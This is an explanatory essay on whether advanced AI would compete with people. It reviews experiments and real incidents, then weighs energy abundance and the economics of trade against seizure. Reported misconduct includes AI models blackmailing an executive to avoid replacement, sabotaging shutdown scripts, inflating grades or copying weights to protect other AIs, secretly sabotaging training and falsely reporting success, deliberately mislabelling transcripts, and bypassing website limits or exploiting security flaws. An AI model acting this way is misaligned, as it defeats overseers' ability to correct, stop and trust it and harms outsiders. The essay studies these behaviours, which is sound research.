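A dramatic result often fits several of these explanations. Suppose a model pursuing its own survival would blackmail someone in 90 percent of runs, and a model acting out a thriller would do so in 80 percent. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should put the survival explanation at only about 53 percent after seeing one case of blackmail. An experiment is more informative if it changes a detail, such as the AI's name, that should affect the model's behavior differently under each explanation.

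### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In Anthropic's best-known test, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In some versions, the agent's instructions make serving American interests its main goal. Claude Opus 4 faced a similar test before its release in May 2025 and threatened to leak an engineer's private information in 84 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. The highest blackmail rate in *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's short account of its later work on the problem, is 96 percent, also for Opus 4.

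The models' written reasoning often follows the logic of instrumental convergence. In one example, a model argues that it must stop Kyle because it could not serve American interests after being wiped. But Opus 4 also used blackmail when the researchers said that its replacement would have similar values. A model that cared only about its goal would have had much less reason to resist a successor that shared it, so this result better fits a model that wanted to keep existing or was acting out a dramatic story.

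In the full report *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) favour the explanation that the model was acting out a story. They think Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and taught the model little about how to behave as an agent with tools, so it fell back on what it had absorbed from human writing, including science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, whereas a settled wish to survive should not depend much on a name.

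Results from retraining also support this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average across three tests of this type. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

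According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Part of that improvement may come from models recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspecting a test raised its blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 percent. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test.

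The prompt's emphasis on a goal also affects how often agents scheme. *SchemeArena* (2026) compares agents with and without an explicit long-term goal and added pressure to achieve it. Four older models schemed in 74 to 81 percent of runs when given the goal, and the pressure added little. Some scheming occurred with neither. So prompts that stress a goal account for much of the behaviour in staged tests. This is only partly reassuring, because companies also give agents goals to get work done.

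### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave AI models a series of problems to solve, and a program in each model's environment was set to shut it down before it finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the program in 79 of 100 runs, according to *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

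A larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted shutdown. How often models resisted depended on the wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. They were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing rules, than in the user's message.

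A reader commenting on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* attributes the behaviour to training on problems that a computer can grade. In this account, the model acts as if a hidden grader will score it, and puts finishing the task ahead of other instructions. The reader predicts that the resistance would disappear if the prompt described a scoring rule that did not reward it. This explanation fits the models' sensitivity to wording better than a general fear of shutdown does.

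An AI that resists shutdown only to finish its task can still be a rival, because it blocks people who want to stop it. But it has no reason to resist once the task is done, whereas an agent that wanted to keep running would still resist. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation that comes close to testing this difference. An operator told an agent running on Gemini to wind up its work, and its instructions said to accept shutdown gracefully. Instead, it copied its memory files to a public site. When the operator objected, it removed the visible request for help but kept a hidden copy. A desire to finish the task does not explain this well. However, this is a single case from a deliberate search for failures, and the model may have been playing the role of a rebellious AI.

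### Fighting over energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple creatures gather food on a grid. Each agent in their version runs on a language model, loses energy with every step, and dies when its energy runs out. The prompt doesn't give agents the goal of surviving, but it mentions that they can share energy or kill each other to take it.

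In the harshest version, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still uses one unit per turn. The researchers also ran a version with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked in the "game" version | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
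|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The sharing figures are for the version without the extra sentence. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials in one version and one of six in the other, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

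Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o had a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when it thought it was playing a game. But this is at least as good evidence for imitation, since a model that continues human text might write a desperate survivor in one setting and a friendly player in the other. They also say that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and both obeyed the order to cross the poison to reach the treasure. Turning back from the poison isn't clear evidence of self-preservation either, because an agent has to stay alive to bring the treasure back.

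The study shows that some models will kill a competitor over a scarce resource without being told to survive. But the competitors were other AI agents, and most of the models did not attack.

### Protecting other AI systems

AI agents may also help each other against people. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ordinary office tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown if done honestly. In one task, the model grades the other AI's poor results. In another, it clears a server that holds the other AI's weights. The model knows about its past dealings with the other AI, but nobody asks it to protect the other AI.

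All eight models sometimes protected another AI by inflating its grades, switching off the shutdown process or copying its weights to another server. The rate reached 99 percent in some conditions when the other AI had been cooperative, and the models sometimes protected it even when it had not. The researchers suggest in Fortune (2026) that the models may be imitating human loyalty, avoiding harm to other agents, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity".

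A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, makes solidarity among AIs a less likely explanation for why models protect one another. It replaced the AI under review with a human employee who would lose their job, and kept the shared history the same. Across the four models compared, protection for the person did not differ significantly from protection for the AI. This result is consistent with imitation of human kindness or a general reluctance to cause harm. The models also seemed to recognize that they were breaking the rules. In 99 percent of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

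The size of the effect is uncertain. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from those in the original study by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran the model. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused the task openly, which still hinders a shutdown but lets people respond.

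The instructions told agents that they needed no permission to complete their task and could not ask for clarification, which may have encouraged them to act alone. This ruled out asking someone first, the most sensible thing for a worried employee to do. The follow-up study *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* therefore includes versions without this wording, and others that explicitly forbid the protective action.

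The follow-up also includes a direct conflict between an AI and a person. The agent must clear a server that holds another AI's weights and a human colleague's important files, and the only other server has room for one of them. The agent has worked equally well with both. In some runs, models made room for both by moving other company files, so the researchers changed the set-up to prevent this. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro instead tried to delete customer records that the company had to keep by law. The agents often looked for a way out of the conflict, but Gemini's solution would have shifted the harm to someone else.

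Suspicion that they were being tested does not seem to explain the agents' protective behaviour in this study. In 16 runs, agents inspected the supposed weights and found the file was almost all zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in the agents' behaviour.

### Sabotage on moral grounds

Some models work against their operators because they think the operators are wrong. Lynch and colleagues placed agents in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to train away a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had already objected on the model's behalf, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. In one transcript, it reasoned that if it cancelled the training openly, the team would restart it, so it secretly made the procedure ineffective and reported success.

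Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run of 20. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped or changed the work without permission but told the team in 13 runs, and Opus 4.7 did the same in two. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test made little visible difference. The researchers had refined the scenario mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results are not a fair basis for ranking the models.

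A second experiment isolates the motive better. Models had to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an order on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in later models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. It did so 28 percent of the time without that sentence, and 17 percent when the prompt said that the opposite label would discourage the behaviour. The transcripts were the same each time, so the stated consequences for later models must have influenced the answer.

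Clearer rules reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 7 percent, mostly because it declined to give a label. In the first version, models from four other companies mislabelled between 1 and 14 percent of transcripts. The comparison is unfair to Claude because the researchers picked cases that Claude models tend to care about.

In these results, the models were competing with people over a decision, in the sense that each side could block the other. Neither a wish to survive nor excessive zeal explains the results well. A model that secretly changes training data takes away people's say over the goals of later models, which is the loss described in premise 2, even if many people would sympathise with its goal of keeping its successors from assisting mass surveillance.

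Agents can also do harm by obeying. In another scenario, a company founder asks an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13. The agents were serving the founder against the investors' interests, so the conflict was between people.

### A preference for AI-written text

Machines could also disadvantage people without disobeying anyone. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between two products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models favored the items with AI-written descriptions, and did so more strongly than human judges.

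AI agents that prefer AI-written text could discriminate against people who do not use AI. If such agents did most of the buying and hiring, even a modest preference could mean fewer sales and jobs for them. But this preference need not involve loyalty to AI. A reanalysis of the data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. A shared preference for a certain style would also lead models to favor AI-written text, and people could benefit from it by having an AI write their descriptions.

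### Incidents outside the laboratory

Real incidents avoid some of the problems of staged tests. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributes most of them to persistence, meaning Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. For example, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's online analysis tool and exploited a security flaw to finish its calculation. Mythos 5 got around a paywall to reach public data.

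Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic found it only after two months. None of these cases suggests a wish to survive or to take anything from people for its own sake. They are consistent with excessive zeal, but they still caused trouble for outsiders.

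In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude behaved worse because it believed it was in a test, which removed a reason for restraint. Researchers often expect the opposite, that a model will look safer than it is when it suspects a test. The prompts for some cybersecurity exercises told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected it to the real internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but not the monitoring and filters that protect its released products.

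Two other incidents look more like conflict with people. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a popular charting program. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* mentions that OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had built a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another. Both incidents show that agents in real settings can treat people's restrictions as obstacles, but neither establishes what the agents wanted beyond their immediate tasks.

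### Inferring the behaviour of far more capable systems

Good behaviour by today's systems is weak evidence that far more capable ones would behave well because, as Bostrom argued, a machine with other aims would also cooperate while it still needed people. The bad behaviour in these experiments does not seem to come from a patient, hidden plan, since many of the agents wrote out their intentions where researchers could read them. A more capable system might conceal its intentions.

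Small samples can also miss rare failures. If a model never sabotages anything in 20 runs, its true rate in that situation could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. No sabotage in 200 runs would lower that limit to about 1.5 percent. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, about 30 of 30,000 agents in the same situation would misbehave. No number of staged runs can settle how a model would act if it believed it had a real chance of taking control.

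It isn't clear whether the problem grows with capability. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected other AIs less than smaller ones did, though not at every step up in size. Claude models did better on the blackmail test as they became more capable, but Anthropic was also improving their training. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods may work less well on stronger models, and that the problem of aligning superintelligent ones remains unsolved.

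Some of these weaknesses could matter more as AI takes over more of the work. An AI monitor may share an agent's objections as well as its blind spots. If the agent secretly sabotaged training that both systems objected to, and the monitor mislabelled the record, people might never learn that a successor had kept a trait they meant to remove. This could happen without either system wanting to survive or to rule people.

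The evidence for premise 4 is much stronger on AI blocking people's decisions than on AI competing with people for resources. In several experiments, AI agents blocked people's decisions, including decisions to shut a system down. None of the experiments shows a model trying to get energy, land or money for itself at people's expense. The agents that fought over energy fought each other, and those that broke rules on real websites mostly did so to finish a task. A far more capable system could use vastly more resources, so the modest amounts that present models seek are weak evidence of how much it would seek.

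## Is there enough energy and matter for both?

People often answer the fear of competition over resources with the abundance objection to premise 4: a superintelligence could get nearly everything it wanted without taking what people need. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, and the other planets, moons and asteroids hold metals that nobody is using. A machine able to build factories in space would gain almost nothing by taking over farmland.

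### What lies beyond the Earth

Bardi expects machines and people to compete for land only at first, and argues mostly from the sunlight available in space. According to Bardi, a solar panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre around the clock, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. That is nearly seven times as much, though Bardi puts the practical advantage at 10 to 15 times. Machines in space would have trouble with radiation and with heat, which they could shed into the vacuum only by radiating it, but Bardi thinks engineers can solve both problems. The Moon has plenty of silicon and aluminium for panels, and its weak gravity makes them easier to lift from there than from Earth.

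Relative to the Earth's own supply, the solar system has less matter to offer than energy. The whole asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass. Even so, it would last more than 20 million years at the rate people now extract materials, about 100 billion tonnes a year, so a machine that wanted a large but limited amount of metal could easily find it away from the Earth. But a machine that wanted as much rock as possible would have a reason to use the Earth, which makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets.

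Even the peaceful outcome Bardi describes leaves people worse off. They keep the temperate and polar regions, but machines mine the remaining ores, so people have to recycle the ruins of their cities. Bardi expects them to end up with simpler technology and a smaller population.

### Seventy-seven dollars out of 170 billion

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky responds to the objection that there is enough energy for both people and machines. He calculates how much energy a machine would give up by leaving people their sunlight. He imagines the machine surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a vast shell of solar collectors. The Earth would keep its sunlight only if the machine left a gap in the shell.

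The size of the gap follows from the Earth's radius, r, and its distance from the Sun, d. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with an area of πr². By the time the light has travelled that far, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, or roughly 174 million gigawatts. Yudkowsky compares this with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it. About 2.2 billion such gifts would use up his fortune, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on. In the same way, a machine collecting the Sun's energy would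 let the Earth's share through only if its goals favoured doing so.

Yudkowsky adds that if a machine did want people to live, it would not need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts of food energy, or 5 millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If crops stored 1 percent of the sunlight falling on them as food, feeding everyone would take 80,000 gigawatts of sunlight, still less than a two-thousandth of what reaches the Earth. Leaving the planet as it is, with its weather, forests and oceans, would take nearly all the sunlight that reaches it. Keeping people alive in shelters would therefore take much less energy than leaving them the planet as it is.

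The comparison with Arnault has a weakness, because people already have the sunlight and would not be asking for it as a gift. Many people who would not give a stranger $77 would not steal $77 from one either. But they refuse to steal out of some respect for the stranger, so the objection helps only if the machine has some respect for people. Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that wealth alone does not make anyone generous, still holds.

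Yudkowsky's argument also depends on at least one machine seeking as much as it can get. A superintelligence could have modest goals, but he doubts that all of them would. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Even if nine machines had modest goals, a tenth could take all of Earth's sunlight unless the others were willing and able to stop it.

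Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent machine could take both the Sun and the biosphere, and would take the biosphere as long as burning it yielded more energy than collecting it required. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. If so, the machine would gain little, since it could burn the biosphere only once, but it would still have no reason to forgo that energy.

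### Industry begins on Earth

The first superintelligences would depend on mines, power stations and chip factories on Earth, and would need them to build anything in space, including a Dyson sphere. As long as expanding on the ground is cheaper than launching, machines and people will need the same land and electricity.

The table shows how quickly growth in machines' power use on Earth could become a problem if it started at 100 gigawatts and doubled every year.

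| Year | Power use | About equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 gigawatts | The peak demand of three New York States |
| 5 | 3,200 gigawatts | The world's present electricity use |
| 14 | 1.6 million gigawatts | 1 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth |
| 21 | 210 million gigawatts | Slightly more than all the sunlight reaching the Earth |
| 52 | 450 million billion gigawatts | Slightly more than the Sun's whole output |

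The table shows what steady doubling would produce and is not a forecast. Shortages of turbines, copper and building permits could slow the growth long before year 14. If the doubling continued, though, there would be little warning, because machines that used 1 percent of the Earth's sunlight would be using all of it seven years later.

Heat would cause trouble earlier, because almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. If the machines ran on fusion or on power beamed down from orbit, their waste heat would warm the Earth by about 1 degree Celsius in year 14 and by more than 7 degrees by year 17, on a rough estimate that ignores changes in clouds, ice and water vapour. Machines could be built to run in air hot enough to kill wheat. But overheating would also make the machines harder to cool, which would give them a reason to move into space.

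Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. That is about one six-millionth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The largest AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.04 gigawatts of power capacity for computing in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

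The table's starting point and growth rate are close to the present trend. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled every year. If that continues, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025. However, a few years of doubling from a small base are weak evidence about the following 20 years.

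So far the conflicts are local. In Memphis, the company xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. The harm to neighbours benefited no one, and people could still have made the company install better filters. If machines owned the turbines and nobody could overrule them, whether they installed better filters would depend on how much they cared about the neighbours.

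Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks pollution of this kind is a more plausible way for machines to kill people than a Dyson sphere. In a comment on Soares's essay, he argues that machines developing as fast as possible would wreck the climate as a by-product. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay them by closer to a month than a year.

The more patient a machine is, the less it loses by waiting a month. One that expects to use the Sun for five billion years and values every year equally would lose about one part in 60 billion of what it hoped to gain, which is less than it would lose from the gap in the Dyson sphere. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, it would lose about 0.9 percent, some 20 million times the Earth's share of sunlight. Impatience makes a machine less likely to spend decades working towards control, but also less willing to wait while people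 move out of the way.

Competition between machines would have a similar effect. If two machine economies both double in size every month and one pauses for a month to protect the climate, it ends up half as large as the other. Christiano considers this sort of conflict the most likely reason for people to die after machines take over. The machines as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but one that delayed alone could lose its share. Soares expects such contests to be short because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the winner could slow down without being overtaken, but it would still need a reason to do so.

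### How little regard would be enough?

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing people, but they draw opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky argues that a machine that does not care about people will not make even a tiny sacrifice for them. Christiano argues that even slight concern for people would be enough, because the sacrifice is so small.

Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase a machine's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is about $100. On the same scale, the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is worth about $45,000 a year. Humanity spends far more than that on things that bring it little practical benefit, such as protecting wild animals. Christiano expects AI systems to come out of training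 with messy preferences, like those people have, and he sees many ways those preferences could include a little concern for the civilization that built them.

With so few resources at stake, slight ill will is also dangerous. A machine that faintly disliked people, or faintly wanted to turn this particular planet into a data centre, would have little reason to hold back. Christiano therefore thinks an AI takeover is about 50 percent likely, rather than almost certain, to involve billions of deaths. Another commenter on Soares's essay first put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 percent of people if it took over at 50 percent, then later lowered it to about 20 percent. None of these figures comes from a model or a data set, so they mainly show that people who take the danger seriously disagree about it.

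Soares replies that his essay concerns completely indifferent machines, and he grants that this is only part of the case for expecting everyone to die. But he thinks getting a machine to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He considers it moderately likely that a machine would care a little about something resembling people. He expects such a machine to replace people with a version it liked better, just as people who love nature might still rid it of suffering if they could.

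*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of how a machine could care about people with bad results. It might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous. Or it might save space by scanning everyone's brain and running the copies on a computer cluster. Yudkowsky and Soares think there are many ways to care about people and that very few of them would lead to a good future.

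The careless wish is one of the weaker examples, because a machine that wanted people to survive would presumably notice that such a wish could kill them all. The brain scan example is harder to dismiss, because the machine could understand what people wanted and still prefer the option that used fewer resources.

It matters a great deal whether a machine values happy minds in general or the particular people who already exist. Suppose it values happy minds in general and can run one on 100 watts, the same power a human body uses. With all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it could run about 1.7 million billion minds, more than 200,000 times the present human population. Leaving the Earth alone would then be a very poor use of that sunlight by the machine's own standards, however generous it was. A machine that cared about existing people would not have this reason to displace them, because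 other minds could not replace them.

One commenter on the essay thinks training on human culture is more likely to produce this second kind of regard. Human morality includes a widespread rule against trampling on others who already exist, whether or not anyone would have chosen to create them. Some of the experiments on present models fit this suggestion, since several models took extra steps to protect a human colleague's job or another AI's weights. But those models gave up nothing by doing so, and nobody knows whether such concern would survive many rounds of redesign.

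### Keeping people for study

A machine with no moral concern for people might still find them useful as a source of knowledge. Elon Musk proposed in July 2023 that the safest AI would be one that is as curious as possible. Fortune (2023) reported his argument that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

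Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that a machine's curiosity about people might not protect them, since many scientists are curious about fruit flies and the flies rarely fare well. A curious machine might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them.

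Curiosity is also a poor reason for a machine to keep very many people. Pollsters can measure a whole country's opinion to within about 3 percentage points by asking a thousand people. A machine would learn more from a larger and more varied sample, but each additional person would teach it less than the one before, and eventually it would learn more from a different experiment. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that a machine looking for interesting minds could build some that interested it more than people do. If it only wanted a record of its own origins, it could store a description of every human brain and use the bodies for something else.

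A better version of the idea relies on uncertainty. Humanity is the only technological civilization anyone knows of, and a machine that expected to meet others one day might want to understand how they develop. It could not be sure in advance which facts about people would matter, and destroying the original would be irreversible. Since keeping people takes so few resources, even a small chance of learning something important could justify it. This gives a machine a reason to delay, and perhaps to preserve a living population somewhere, but not to leave that population free or to keep all eight billion people.

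### When abundance protects people

Abundant energy and matter reduce what a machine would give up by sparing people, so they help only if the machine is willing to give up something. A machine that needs a fixed amount of resources has no use for the Earth once it has enough from elsewhere. A machine that always seeks more will spare people only if it has some regard for those who already exist, and the less it gives up by sparing them, the less regard it needs. If it has no regard for them, it won't give up even a small amount, however large the solar system is.

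How much a machine would have to give up to spare people also changes over time. Suppose a machine always wants more but values people's survival at a millionth of everything it could hope to gain. Once it had surrounded the Sun, it would leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, because it would value people's survival about 2,000 times as much as the energy it gave up. But if the same machine were still building on the ground and had a yearly discount factor of 0.9, it would not accept a month's delay to keep the climate livable, because it would count the delay as a loss nearly 9,000 times as large as the value it placed on people's survival. Its regard for people would protect them least in the early years, while it still needed the Earth, although people might then still own many of the mines, factories and power stations it depended on.

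## Would it trade with people or take from them?

A superintelligence that needed people's mines, farms and power stations could buy what it wanted from the owners or take it. Premise 5 is that displacing people would serve it better than dealing with them or leaving them alone. The usual objection is the finding from economics that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

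### Hot dogs and buns

A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. The English economist David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817. Yudkowsky explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries, then argues that it won't save anyone from a superintelligence.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
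| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. Suppose each country wants 30 of each. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in total. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hot dogs and 20 on buns, or 50 in total.

Now suppose Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9 hours, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and no buns. After the exchange, each country has its 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

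Trade works here because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both benefit from any exchange rate between those two figures, and they trade at two buns per hot dog.

If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both, the ratio would stay the same and Freedonia would still gain from the deal, but it would save 3.6 seconds instead of an hour. If negotiating with Sylvania and waiting for the delivery took longer than that, Freedonia would do better to make its own hot dogs. Wanting more hot dogs would not save Freedonia much more time, because Sylvania can make only so many.

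### A wage that doesn't cover food

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay by the economics blogger Noah Smith, applies the same reasoning to jobs. Smith imagines an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. Society gets $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, so people keep the job even though the AI is five times better at it.

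The example assumes that computing power is scarce for reasons that don't affect people. Smith thinks this is plausible because chip factories keep getting more expensive. But if energy were the only limit, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. Smith now presents the essay as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres may use.

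In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argues that wages could fall too low to live on. Barnett is one of the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so this worry does not depend on expecting an attack. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is a × Y/L. Machines that can do any job count as labour.

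Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If machines multiply the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 16 percent of what it was. If they also multiply capital by 100, the wage falls to 63 percent, because the amount of land is fixed. Technology would then have to raise productivity by 58 percent to restore the original wage.

Barnett thinks technology may well do this for many years, but not forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When only people work, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers starve and the resulting shortage of labour pushes wages back up. Machines remove this floor, because they can keep working as long as their running costs are covered. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence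 within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a similar result from a 2025 model by the economist Restrepo, in which wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. If that cost is 50 cents an hour, nobody has a reason to pay a person more for the same work.

Some economic arguments are more hopeful. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argues that people are different enough from AI to specialise and trade with it, and that the owners of AI will spend some of their gains on things people make. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives sport, entertainment and companionship as examples of work where customers may want a person. Both essays accept that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage.

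Sylvania is never worse off for trading, because it can always go back to baking buns on its own land, but a worker who owns nothing has no such fallback. People who own land, or shares in the machines, could live on rent or profits however low wages fell, as long as the machines respected their property.

### When taking beats trading

Comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking what the other party has. If trade with Sylvania saved Freedonia one hour and annexing Sylvania's fields saved two, even after subtracting the time spent on the invasion, Freedonia would do better to invade. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlement of the Americas, where Native Americans' work was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than Native Americans' land. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would do better to trade with people than to take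 their sunlight only if people could produce more with it than the superintelligence could.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the same point about labour, since nobody has to pay people they can force to work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who makes a hundred cat videos a day for an AI. If the world were to last only one day, the AI would try to seize the person's resources even with a one in 50,000 chance of success, because they are worth so much more to it than the videos. It would hold back only if a failed attempt would leave it sufficiently worse off. Trade therefore helps people who already have some protection against seizure, but it does not give them that protection.

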